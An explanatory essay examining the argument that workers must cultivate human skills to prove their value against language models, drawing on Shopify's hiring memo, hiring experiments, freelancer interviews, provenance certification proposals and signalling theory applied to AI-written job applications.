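# The argument that workers must cultivate human skills to prove their value against language models

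## The argument, its premises and its two versions

The human-skills argument is the view that, because language models do more and more work, people should build skills the models lack and show employers that they have them. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write, translate, summarise and produce computer code on request. "Human skills" are the abilities that advocates expect only people to have, such as judgment, empathy, leadership and trust. Many writers call them soft skills, and some now prefer "durable skills". Careers offices, workforce charities, business magazines and AI executives all give this advice, usually in a sentence or two, and seldom explain the reasoning. It combines a forecast about machines with a forecast about wages, and some versions add a view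 of what makes a person valuable.

### How advocates put it

Bussewitz (2026) gathered advice on human skills from several specialists for a June 2026 Associated Press article, *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts*. The most prominent is Maria Flynn, who runs Jobs for the Future, an American job-training nonprofit. Flynn argues that AI is least likely to take over the "most distinctly human" skills, such as building relationships, settling conflicts and ethical judgment. She calls these skills durable because "they hold their value across economic shifts and technological change", and reports that employers look for good communicators even when advertising technical jobs such as IT support.

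The other experts in the article differ about how long the advantage will last. Colleen Adler of the consulting firm Gartner said that AI does not yet mimic human connection but that this could change. Marco Iansiti, a Harvard Business School professor, thinks gut feelings are unlike anything an AI system does, but he limited the claim to "at least this generation of AI." Heather Stefanski, who heads learning and development at the consultancy McKinsey, went further and said that the firm does not expect AI to replicate creative decision-making in ambiguous situations. People who repeat the advice often leave it unclear whether they mean today's products or all future ones, though the two claims support very different career plans.

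Gilman argues in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Noema, that when technology makes one ingredient of work nearly free, the others gain value. Gilman's example is a corporate law firm. Junior associates used to earn their salaries by drafting clean contracts, but a model can now draft one in minutes. The firm still needs somebody who can foresee which clause will cause political trouble and negotiate a settlement without damaging relations with the regulator. Gilman therefore expects the most valuable skills to be those that people exercise "orally and socially", such as persuasion and trust-building, and calls the result a judgment economy. Gilman writes "(yet)" after several statements about what AI cannot do, and concedes at the end that progress may overtake them.

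The most careful statement of the argument is 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, an article by Todd (2025), who co-founded that career-advice organisation. Todd starts with bank tellers, whose number in an average American branch fell from 21 to 13 after cash machines spread in the 1990s. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades while tellers spent more of their time talking to customers. Then online banking replaced much of the branch itself, and teller numbers have fallen since a peak in 2008. Partial automation had raised the value of the tellers' remaining work, but more thorough automation lowered it. From this Todd derives four tests for a skill worth learning: it is hard for AI, it helps people put AI to use, it produces something the world would buy far more of, and it is hard for other people to learn.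 Skills such as leadership pass, but so does the trade of a data-centre electrician, which is not a soft skill.

Dalvi (2025) puts the case most bluntly in the blog post *Someone using AI won't take your job. AI will*. Dalvi rejects the popular slogan that workers will lose their jobs to people who use AI, arguing that everyone has the same tools, so skill with them gives no lasting edge, and that AI agents (programs that carry out whole pieces of work with little supervision) will compete for the jobs directly. Dalvi concludes, "In order to survive, we must outcompete AI and do what it can't."

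### An older idea, and what language models changed

Economists described wages as the outcome of a race between education and technology long before language models appeared. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology* that new machines raise employers' demand for educated workers, schools raise the supply, and the pay gap between graduates and other workers widens when supply falls behind. The practical lesson for workers was to stay in school. David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues had already argued in 2003 that computers took over routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, and so raised the relative value of analysis and of dealing with people. Gilman cites that work as a forerunner, along with the advice of Hal Varian, formerly Google's chief economist, that job-seekers should offer "a scarce, complementary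 service to something that is getting ubiquitous and cheap."

Defenders of a general education reached the same conclusion well before ChatGPT. Kay (2015), in *A liberal education is now more useful than job-specific skills*, argued that technology had made it less important to know things and more important to know what is known. The Art of Manliness' *The Surprising Power of a "Useless" Liberal Arts Education* (2017), a podcast interview with the writer George Anders, promoted liberal arts degrees as useful and even lucrative in a high-tech economy. Most career advice of that decade recommended programming and data skills instead. 80,000 Hours itself told readers to learn to code, and demand for coders and data scientists then rose sharply.

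Language models brought the written, knowledge-based work that graduates did within reach of automation, including much of the work that earlier advisers had recommended as safe. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because someone could write down its rules, but nobody could write down the rules for a good paragraph. A language model learns from examples instead, and the internet holds an enormous number of examples of drafting, summarising, translating and coding. Models now seem rather good even at Kay's skill of knowing what is known.

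Earlier forecasts about human skills have fared badly too. As Todd points out, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted in the 2010s that social and creative skills would resist automation, but many people now use chatbots for therapy, and models brainstorm and write poetry in many styles.

Some of the older advice has returned with more force. Penn Career Services' *The Revenge of the Liberal Arts* (2025) tells students at the University of Pennsylvania that AI "has quietly mastered most of the technical tasks" that once secured a good start to a career, and that telling stories and building trust now matter most. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code*, reports similar advice from Clark, who expects liberal arts degrees to do well and thinks students should avoid "rote programming".

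### A junior copywriter, and the terms of the debate

In a hypothetical case, a junior copywriter applies for a first job at a small advertising agency. The agency wants someone to draft product descriptions and promotional emails, adapt them to each client's house style, check facts and spelling, present the drafts to clients, and rewrite them if a client objects. The applicant sends an English degree, a folder of samples and a covering letter written for this agency.

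Each of those activities is a task, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Technology usually takes over tasks, and the employer then decides what happens to the job. In NYU's *How to AI-Proof Your Job*, Professor Oded Nov advises people to list their own tasks and treat the most rule-based and repeatable ones as the most vulnerable. That is a sound first step, but language models have made the test less reliable. A model can write a lively description of a garden chair in seconds, even though the task follows no fixed rule.

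Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. A copywriter's exposure is high because most of the tasks consist of producing text. High exposure does not mean job loss. An agency might hire fewer copywriters, or cheap copy might bring in many small clients who could never afford an agency before, which is roughly how banks came to employ more tellers. Researchers also have to infer exposure from something they can measure. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) ran four models through 263 written tasks covering all 35 skills in the US Labor Department's list. Such a test cannot include a copywriter's meeting with an angry client, and Jadhav and Danve warn that the scores apply to text versions of the skills and do not directly measure whether a model can do a whole occupation.

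How people use a model matters as much as what it can do. In automation use, the model does the task in a person's place, as when the agency's owner pastes the client's brief into a model and publishes whatever comes back. In complementary use, the model helps the person do the task, as when the copywriter asks for ten headlines, throws away nine and rewrites the tenth. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts samples of conversations into these two kinds and calls complementary use "augmentation". Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported a split of 57% complementary and 43% automation in February 2025. Automation use then overtook complementary use for a time, but by November 2025 Anthropic counted 52% complementary and 45% automation on its Claude.ai service. Anthropic finds that automation use dominates when companies' own software sends the requests.

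These shares describe one company's conversations and are a poor guide to employment. A copywriter who works closely with a model may produce as much as three did before, so the agency may never advertise the other two jobs, even though every conversation would count as complementary.

Human capital is knowledge and skill that make a worker more productive, such as the ability to write a sentence that sells chairs. A signal is something an employer can see that indicates ability because it is harder for less able people to produce. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973, with education as the main example. A degree can help its holder get hired even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that weaker candidates would have found it harder to finish. The copywriter's covering letter used to work as a signal because a poor writer could not easily produce a good one. Now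 that a model can write a passable letter for anybody, the employer has a harder time seeing the applicant's human capital, even though it has not changed.

Knowledge also comes in two kinds, codified and tacit. Codified knowledge is what people have written down and can teach from texts, such as grammar, the client's style guide and the standard structures of an advertisement. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained through experience, such as knowing that a particular client means "shorter" when they say "bolder". Models learn mostly from text, so they are strong on codified knowledge. This is consistent with Todd's account in the 80,000 Hours article, which is that models do worst where data are thin and nobody can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, as in running a company, where success takes years to show.

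The boundary between the two can move, however, because employers can record what their workers know. Gilman describes companies that capture their employees' institutional knowledge and working habits to build them into models. An agency that records every client call may eventually give a model much of what only the senior copywriter used to know.

### The five premises

Advocates rarely set the argument out in steps. It needs at least these:

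1. Language models now do work by which people used to show their value.
2. Workers must therefore show what they add beyond what the model produces.
3. Some skills will stay scarce in machines.
4. People can build these skills and prove that they have them.
5. Employers will pay for them.

The conclusion is that people should cultivate these skills. Premise 1 is the easiest to defend, since anyone can watch a model write the copywriter's product descriptions.

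The "therefore" in premise 2 leaves out a decision by employers. When a model can draft product descriptions, employers still decide whether copywriters must justify their jobs. Shopify's chief executive made a decision of this kind in a 2025 memo about new hires. An agency could equally well redesign the junior job around client meetings and go on hiring as before.

Premise 3 holds if buyers want more of a skill than machines supply at a comparable price, or if they want it from a person, even if machines also have the skill. In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd lists reasons why buyers might want a person, including legal liability and a preference for the human touch. But such a preference protects a wage only if customers will pay the difference. Todd gives the counterexample that most people would rather have live musicians at a wedding, yet most weddings use recorded music because it is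 much cheaper.

This premise may also weaken over time. When Todd wrote in June 2025, AI could manage software tasks of about an hour, and long, messy projects looked safe for people. But Todd wrote that AI was also improving rapidly at messy work and might overtake most people at it relatively soon, although the messiest and longest projects could stay out of its reach for decades.

The research group Epoch AI built an economic model in which, on its default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold as the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks, then collapse in the late 2030s once machines can do those tasks too. If people stay necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely. Todd concludes that workers should learn the scarce skills in either case because they will pay well for a while, but it is unknown how long that will last.

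Some advocates do not assume that AI will fall short of human abilities. Lawrence and Spector (2026), in *The Synthesis Is Here*, accept that AI will match or exceed many of them and argue for fusing the liberal arts with technology. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026), an analysis of job advertisements, describes reasoning, creativity and collaboration as areas where people complement AI rather than compete with it. Both positions are compatible with a weak form of premise 3, in which a person and a model together do better than the model alone. This premise would fail for copywriters if a copywriter working with a model no longer did better than the model alone.

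Premise 4 requires workers both to learn a skill and to prove they have it. Jobs for the Future (JFF) evidently thinks that proving skills still needs work. JFF's *Advancing AI-Resilient Early-Career Pathways* (2026) presents projects meant to help young workers build skills and "demonstrate readiness". One is an assessment by the education company Wayground that would turn a learner's handling of realistic AI-assisted tasks into a result employers can read. Gilman worries that learning will become harder, because people acquire judgment by working beside those who already have it, and the junior posts where this happens will be among the first to go. The copywriter may therefore need the job to gain the skill required to get it.

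Advocates usually support premise 5 with job advertisements. Solutions Review, a technology publication, cites an analysis by the organisation America Succeeds of nearly 76 million postings, in which 76% asked for at least one durable skill, up from 64% four years earlier. It introduces the figures as "what the market is actually paying for", but they don't measure pay. An agency can add "excellent communicator" to an advertisement at no cost, even if it wouldn't pay a better communicator more.

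Premises 4 and 5 are also in tension. If nearly everyone can build a skill, its supply grows and wages for it fall, which is why Todd's tests include whether a skill is hard for others to learn. Todd expects demand for waiters in good restaurants to hold up because diners want people to serve them, but expects their wages to keep pace with the economy at most, because many people can learn the work. Advice that helps the first copywriters who follow it may therefore do little for those who follow it after many others have.

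### Pay and worth

The practical version of the argument is that building human skills is a worker's best way to protect pay and employment. Because this compares human skills with the alternatives, it can be false even if all five premises are true. The copywriter could instead spend the same year learning to run AI systems or training as an electrician. Todd's article is otherwise favorable to human skills, but his top piece of advice is to learn to use AI to solve real problems.

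The moral version is the claim that people have to justify their place, or their worth, by outdoing machines. Few writers defend it openly. It tends to be implied by the word "valuable", which can mean either that something fetches a good price or that it deserves esteem. An opinion essay in the Los Angeles Times (2025) argues that as machines improve, "the most valuable human traits may not be technical but moral and interpersonal", and quotes the journalist Steven Levy, who told graduates that their humanity is a superpower no computer can have. A commentary in Fortune (2025) urges workers to protect their jobs by leaning into "our full humanity". Both pieces are meant to encourage, but they recommend kindness and character as defences against redundancy, and a reader could fairly conclude that someone who loses a job to a model had too little humanity. Flynn is more careful, writing that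 durable skills make a worker valuable "at work".

The practical version can be true while the moral version is false. Suppose agencies come to pay copywriters who are good with clients a third more than those who only draft. The practical advice would then be sound, at least for copywriters, but it would not follow that a shy copywriter deserves less respect or that a retired one no longer matters. The extra pay depends on how many people are good with clients and how much agencies want them. It would shrink if such people became common, even though none of them had become less considerate. Nor does anyone's worth drop when a company releases a better model. Someone who accepts the moral version has to say that it does, and that nobody will be worth anything if machines ever surpass people at everything.

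Some supporters of a broad education object to justifying it by its value to employers. Ellis, in *What the Future of Higher Education Demands of Us*, agrees that employers will still value critical thinking and communication, but calls this "a thin argument" for the liberal arts because it reduces them to marketable skills. In the National Academies' *Navigating the Turbulent Future of AI and Work*, Antonio Delgado of Miami Dade College ties durable skills to employability, while Katy Knight of the Siegel Family Endowment says the purpose of schooling is to produce a well-rounded citizen who can make choices, "not necessarily just someone who will be a good worker".

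Rejection also means something different under each version. If forty agencies turn down the junior copywriter, the rejections are evidence about the market for entry-level copywriting jobs under the practical version, and perhaps a reason to try another trade, whereas under the moral version they are a judgment of the applicant as a person.

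## What workers are now asked to prove

The human-skills argument includes little discussion of its second premise, that workers must show what they add beyond what a model produces. Employers and buyers make at least three different demands of this kind. One agency may ask why it should hire a junior copywriter when a model can write the product descriptions. Another may assume that every applicant uses a model, and ask whether this one gets more out of it than the rest. A client may want to know that a person wrote the text. Meeting one demand can make another harder to meet. A portfolio of forty campaigns written with a model in a month might win over an agency that wants speed but lose a client who wants a human author.

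### Showing that a model cannot do the job

The best-known case is a memo by Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops. Lütke sent it to staff in March 2025 and posted it publicly in April because, he said, someone was leaking it. He wrote that "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before they ask for more staff or resources. He suggested that they imagine how their area would look if autonomous AI agents were already part of the team.

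Lütke also expected every employee to use AI effectively, and Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Because the company was growing by 20–40% a year, he wrote, "you must improve by at least that every year just to re-qualify", a standard he also applied to himself. At that rate, people would have to become between two and a half and five times as good at their jobs in five years. Lütke measured his staff against the company's growth rather than against AI, which he expected to make the target easier to reach. Still, "re-qualify" sounds close to the moral version of the human-skills argument, because it suggests that workers have to win their jobs back each year.

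Shopify's hiring rule puts the burden of proof on teams that want to grow, and doesn't require current employees to show that a model could not do their jobs. Commentators blurred this distinction within days. Nolan (2025), in *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can't do jobs*, wrote that the company would make new hires only if employees could prove that AI couldn't do the work. BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job* said they had to demonstrate that AI "can't help them", a far harder test, since a model can help with almost any office task. The Ben's Bites newsletter article *Reflexive AI use isn't optional anymore* offered to explain what the memo "really signals to the rest of us".

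The rule does harm individuals, though mostly people outside the company. If an agency's creative team decides that a model can do a junior copywriter's job well enough, the agency never advertises the job, and the copywriters who might have applied have no chance to make their case.

*What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI*, a commentary from the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that the rule is unworkable because "you can't prove a negative". At that time AI mostly helped people with their work rather than replacing them. Forrester thought it was already hard to show what the tools were worth, and harder still to show that no use of them would be enough to do the work.

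The best reply is that Lütke asked for something weaker than proof. A team has to explain why it can't do a specific task with the tools it has, and it can find that out by trying. An agency team that wants a copywriter could run fifty briefs through a model, count the drafts clients accept, log the hours staff spend repairing the rest, and compare the total cost with a salary. This test wouldn't prove that no model could ever do the job, but a manager doesn't need that proof to decide on one post.

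This answers the logical objection, but the trial can still mislead. A bad result may only mean that the team prompted badly, and Lütke warns in his own memo that many people give up after one disappointing answer. Results also go out of date. Forrester wrote that the promise of AI agents "remains mostly in the future", which was fair in the spring of 2025. In a September 2026 interview, Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke*, Lütke said that very few people at Shopify still write code directly, and that up to about half of the proposed changes to its software begin as conversations with an AI agent called River in the company's chat. A team that correctly found in April 2025 that agents could not do its coding might well have found that they could eighteen months later.

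By November Lütke was saying that the programmer's job of typing code line by line was over, according to *Shopify執行長稱「程式設計師」時代已結束* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese daily newspaper 自由時報. Yet Shopify's engineers still review changes and write some of the most complex parts by hand. A company can evidently decide that a model can do most of a task and still want people involved. Lütke's explanation in the September interview was that "machines can't take responsibility", because nobody can hold them to account when something goes wrong.

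Other parts of the 2025 policies have softened. According to *Tobi Lütke* (Dobler, 2026), Lütke said in late 2026 that the AI question in Shopify's staff reviews had never counted. He had not told employees this in his memo, where he said that opting out of AI would not work, so they had good reason to treat the question as a test.

The language-learning company Duolingo went further than Shopify in 2025. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that it would judge employees partly on their use of AI, replace human contractors with AI, and add staff only where a team could not automate the work. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that von Ahn backtracked in May 2026. He said that he had got carried away by how well AI performed in demonstrations, and that if Duolingo generated 1,000 stories for learners, about 20%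 would be "pure slop". His complaint was about quality at scale, so a company could share it and still make teams try automation before they hire. Some of the human work has also moved to checking, since somebody has to read all 1,000 stories to find the 800 or so that are usable.

### Showing that one does more with a model than others do

Workers at a company like Shopify no longer gain much by arguing that a model can't do a task. They have to show that they use the model well, and the easiest thing to show is how much they produce. Lütke complained in September that lazy work now takes the form of too much output. He described colleagues sending each other "slop grenades," long AI-generated emails and code changes that the sender never properly read, leaving the recipient to check them.

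A survey that Osmonbekov reports suggests that sending "workslop", AI output that looks finished but needs rework, is widespread. BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab questioned 962 American full-time desk workers in 2026. More than half (52.7%) said they had sent workslop to colleagues. This was more common where employers encouraged AI use, though those firms may simply have more AI output of every kind. About 38% had received workslop, and they estimated that they spent an average of 3.4 hours a month repairing it, up from two hours in the previous year's survey. These figures are people's own estimates. Respondents also judged colleagues who sent workslop to be less competent and less friendly, and 36% of those who had received it wanted to avoid working with the sender. Workers who try to prove their skill with a model by producing more may therefore lose the trust that advocates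 of human skills tell them to build.

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) tested whether listing AI skills on a CV helps candidates get interviews. In August and September 2025 they used an online research platform to recruit 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all of them in the UK and the US. Each person saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and had to pick one candidate from each pair to interview, for a total of 22,195 comparisons. The CVs were for office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers. The researchers randomly varied whether a candidate mentioned no AI skills, claimed some without evidence, or held a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

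Recruiters had to choose between two candidates, so one with no advantage would be chosen half the time. When the candidates were otherwise evenly matched, AI skills raised that chance by an amount that depended heavily on the job.

| Job | Chance of selection with AI skills | Recruiters with a negative view of AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | about 60–72% | 22.0% |
| Office assistant | about 55–60% | 24.8% |
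| Graphic designer | about 50–62% | 43.8% |

Stephany and colleagues put the overall gain at 8 to 15 percentage points, but a graphic designer who merely claimed AI skills gained almost nothing.

For some applicants, AI skills made up for other disadvantages. When neither candidate claimed AI skills, recruiters chose a candidate of about 60 over one of about 32 only 30–38% of the time. AI certificates gave older office assistants and software engineers roughly even odds. For an office assistant without a degree, a university's AI certificate raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points.

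Apart from that group, candidates who just listed AI skills did nearly as well as those with certificates. Recruiters were rewarding a claim that anyone can type, much as anyone can now generate a fluent covering letter, and the experiment could not show whether these candidates would achieve more at work. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose a software engineer with AI skills nearly 75% of the time. Among those who used it monthly or never, AI skills made little difference in any of the three jobs.

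The experiment is also a limited guide for career advice because recruiters chose one candidate from each pair, and the effect comes from pairs in which only one had AI skills. If both had listed the same skills, neither could have gained an advantage from them. Stephany and colleagues ask what will happen as these skills go from being a novelty to a standard requirement. They also note that the recruiters' choices were hypothetical and that the three office jobs studied may not represent other jobs. The experiment didn't compare AI skills with human skills such as communication, so it doesn't show which a worker should prioritize.

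*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) gives some idea of what happens once everybody has generative AI tools. Hasan, who had worked as a platform freelancer for three years, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025. They sold design, software, marketing and writing to clients on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one said they used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen said both.

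Eleven of the sixteen freelancers who saw replacement happening expected it to happen to somebody else. They thought it would affect beginners and people who don't update their skills, basic tasks such as simple logos, or other trades. Mehedi Hasan Limon, who runs a digital marketing agency, thought that AI would replace "those who cannot do anything", while the fairly good would use it to produce more. A web developer felt sorry for the graphic designers and content writers. For these freelancers, adopting AI and learning new skills worked as a kind of insurance, and it had some real benefits. One student who builds websites said that she no longer writes 40% of her own code.

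But clients noticed that the work had become quicker. Sajjad Hossain, who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, remembered an unwritten rule among fellow freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. Now people were doing it for one, two or three. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation, said that when she asks clients why they have offered less, they reply, "I can do this with AI, too."

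During a price negotiation, that client made the same demand of Jahan that Lütke made of his teams. The burden of proof would have been on Jahan to show that a model could not do the job, not on the client to show that it could. Hasan points out that a task can lose value because a client believes a model can do it, whether or not the model does it well. This is one route to commoditisation, in which employers or clients treat workers as interchangeable and choose them more by price.

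In what Hasan calls an "adoption bind", each freelancer takes up AI to stay ahead, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the time saved becomes a reason to lower the price.

The interviews are weak evidence of how often this happens. Only three people directly described pressure on prices, and nobody said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Hossain first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, then design templates and AI. Hasan found the thirty interviewees through personal networks and Facebook groups, and twenty-five of them were students. Everything they said about clients is second-hand. Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test and suggests tracking the price of the same kind of task over time.

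Some freelancers did end up in a better position. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. This helps senior developers, but the beginners in Hasan's study were losing the simple jobs that might have taught them to do the difficult ones.

### Showing that a person did the work

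Some buyers want work that a person has done without a model, but they can seldom tell from the finished text or picture whether they have got it. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue that cheap machine output will make verified human work scarce and therefore more valuable, but only if workers can prove that the work is theirs. They want policymakers to treat the means of proof as labour infrastructure, a shared system that workers depend on for their pay, rather than as a luxury label like "handmade". They say workers should be able to take the proof from one platform to another, and no platform should control it.

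McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish three sorts of work that could benefit. In therapy, care or tutoring, the client is paying for another person's attention. With handmade pottery or art, the buyer values the object's origin. With lawyers, doctors and engineers, somebody has to bear responsibility for the judgment, which Lütke says a machine can't do. The copywriter's product descriptions fit none of these very well. They expect AI to push prices down most where the work is standard and easy to check, buyers accept "good enough", and nobody cares who made it, which is largely true of copy for a garden chair.

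Their evidence that buyers pay more comes from three studies. Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found in 2015 that a "handmade" label raises the value people see in a product. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues found that people value the same artwork more when a label credits it to a human. In 2026, Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas ran auctions that gave bidders a reason to bid what they thought a work was worth, and bidders offered less for art they believed involved AI. Even slight AI involvement caused a large drop in bids.

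These results are about crafts and art, and McGurk and Khachaturov rate their own claim as "supported in bounded domains". They give little reason to think that a software buyer or a marketing manager would pay extra for human authorship. The studies also measure the effect of what buyers believe. A false label that people trust would presumably earn the same premium as a true one, so sellers have a reason to lie.

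McGurk and Khachaturov borrow Michael Spence's theory of signals to say when a label can survive this. The condition is

c_A > π > c_H

where π is the extra amount buyers pay for work with a credible human label, c_H is what it costs a person to document that they did the work, and c_A is what it costs a seller of machine output to fake the claim, counting the legal and reputational risk. Suppose that a client will pay £40 more for an article by a verified human writer. If documenting the work costs the writer £10 and faking it would cost a cheat £100, honest writers get the label and cheats don't bother. If better imitation lowers the cost of faking to £30, cheating pays, and the label no longer tells the client anything.

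McGurk and Khachaturov expect AI to raise the premium for human-made products and make them cheaper to fake. Both changes would make cheating more profitable, so the human label would need better and better checking to keep working. McGurk and Khachaturov take some comfort from the fact that a machine-made product can't truthfully carry the label, but a forger can still profit if buyers believe it.

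Work that people and models do together is even harder to certify. McGurk and Khachaturov expect most work to be of this kind, and propose to certify it by asking whether a particular person's judgment, attention, authorship or responsibility is part of what the buyer is paying for. A copywriter who interviews a company's founder, decides what story to tell and lets a model tidy the grammar would probably pass. The standard is sensible, but if buyers mark work down sharply for even slight AI involvement, as the auction result suggests, an honest certificate that mentions the model could cost the copywriter most of the premium. Graphic designers face a similar conflict. Recruiters in the hiring experiment were somewhat more likely to interview a designer with certified AI skills, but the same skills might put off a buyer who wants art made by hand.

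Existing tools don't establish who did what. Content Credentials, a technical standard for recording a file's history, can log edits and the use of AI, but these records don't show whose judgment mattered. McGurk and Khachaturov reject software for detecting AI writing as a basis for certification because it is still too unreliable. They want sworn or certified statements of each person's role, such as author, reviewer or the party responsible for mistakes.

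Even a working system for certifying human work might help few people. McGurk and Khachaturov concede that factories usually drove down the earnings of skilled hand workers rather than making their products rare and prized, though they think AI differs because it also competes in markets where people care who made a thing. They expect the buyers to be mainly rich people and institutions that need someone to be accountable, and they expect few people to make a living this way. Platforms that control the certificates could keep the extra money buyers pay for human work. Care workers, many of them women or migrants on low pay, may do the most human work and be least able to afford a certificate.

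Proving that work is human can also become a burden. The surest way for a copywriter to show that no model wrote a page would be to let someone record every draft and keystroke. McGurk and Khachaturov would prohibit that, along with any monitoring of workers' emotions, and keep only the smallest record that supports the claim. That record may not convince a client who already suspects the copywriter. McGurk and Khachaturov classify the idea that such a system would strengthen workers' bargaining power as "under-tested".

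## Why old proofs of ability stopped working

Workers have to convince employers that they have skills the employers cannot see. Premise 4 of the human-skills argument assumes they can. Until recently, workers relied on covering letters, portfolios, degrees and references, but a model can now write the letter and produce much of the portfolio. Economists have studied covering letters closely because online job platforms record every application, price and hiring decision.

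### How a letter worked as a signal

Spence's theory of signals is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that a tailored letter takes an able copywriter one hour and a less able one four hours, that both value an hour at $10, and that an applicant whom the agency takes for able gains $25. The letter costs the able copywriter $10 and brings in $25, so writing it pays. It would cost the less able copywriter $40, so that person sends something generic. An agency that treats every tailored letter as the work of an able applicant turns out to be right, and has no reason to change its mind. The letter works because the reward lies between the two costs:

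cost to the able ($10) < reward ($25) < cost to the less able ($40)

McGurk and Khachaturov's condition for a trustworthy human-made label has the same form. If a language model cuts the work to five minutes for both copywriters, each one's time costs about 83 cents at $10 an hour.

| Applicant | Cost by hand | Net gain by hand | Cost with a model | Net gain with a model, while the agency still trusts letters |
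|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | $10 | $15 | $0.83 | about $24 |
| Less able | $40 | –$15 | $0.83 | about $24 |

Both copywriters now send a tailored letter, so the agency learns nothing from it. This happens before the cost of a letter gets close to zero. It happens as soon as the less able copywriter can finish in under two and a half hours, because the letter then costs less than the $25 it brings in.

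The gains in the last column disappear once the agency notices and treats every applicant as average. If one applicant in five is able, being taken for average is worth $5. The able copywriter's gain drops from $15 to about $4, and the less able copywriter, who used to gain nothing, also gains about $4. Both probably keep sending letters, since an applicant without one would stand out.

Losing a signal can even help able people, because they no longer spend an hour per application proving themselves. In this example, if more than about 63% of applicants were able, the average would be high enough for the able to do better without the letter. Spence's model explains how a signal stops working, but how much harm this does depends on the market.

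### What a tailored proposal was worth

On Freelancer.com, clients post short jobs such as building a website, and freelancers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin said employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, and "it's really hard to figure out who is good and who is bad".

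Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the platform between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they drew. They wanted a measure of tailoring that, before ChatGPT, a worker could have raised only by spending time on that particular job. They had a language model grade proposals against the job post on nine questions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was almost identical to another from the same worker. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

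Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical proposal and a clearly better one) raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less. This was a substantial advantage, since bids ran from $30 to $250. The advantage came from tailoring the proposal to the job, since employers paid nothing detectable for general quality on its own.

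A proposal used to be evidence of a worker's ability because writing a good one took effort. The same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer, and hired workers who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, a better-tailored proposal was worth about $15, down from $26, and its score no longer predicted whether the job would end with a five-star rating. Proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower.

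Proposals' scores were more spread out in 2024 than before, so growing similarity between proposals doesn't explain why employers lost interest. They could still find better-tailored proposals, but had less reason to care about them.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if the signal vanished completely. They modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, in which abler workers need less effort to write good proposals, as in Spence's theory. Then they removed the proposals, so employers could judge only by price and visible facts such as country and reputation. In this simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

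Average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not easily compete by cutting their prices. Employers gained slightly because lower pay more than made up for weaker workers, while workers were worse off.

In their model, Galdin and Silbert infer ability from the prices workers asked and the time they put into proposals, without testing anyone's programming. A good programmer who hated writing to clients could therefore count as less able.

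### What happened when the writing tool arrived

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the arrival of the same writing tool, using 5.8 million bids on web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Freelancer.com launched the tool, called the AI Bid Writer, on 19 April 2023. It drafts a letter for a particular job in one click. Only workers on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and employers could not see who had. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post.

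Before the tool, only about one bid in 170 led to an offer. Galdin and Silbert found that workers spent an average of a minute and a half on each proposal, so a freelancer would spend about four hours on applications for every offer. This helps explain how such short proposals could work as a signal.

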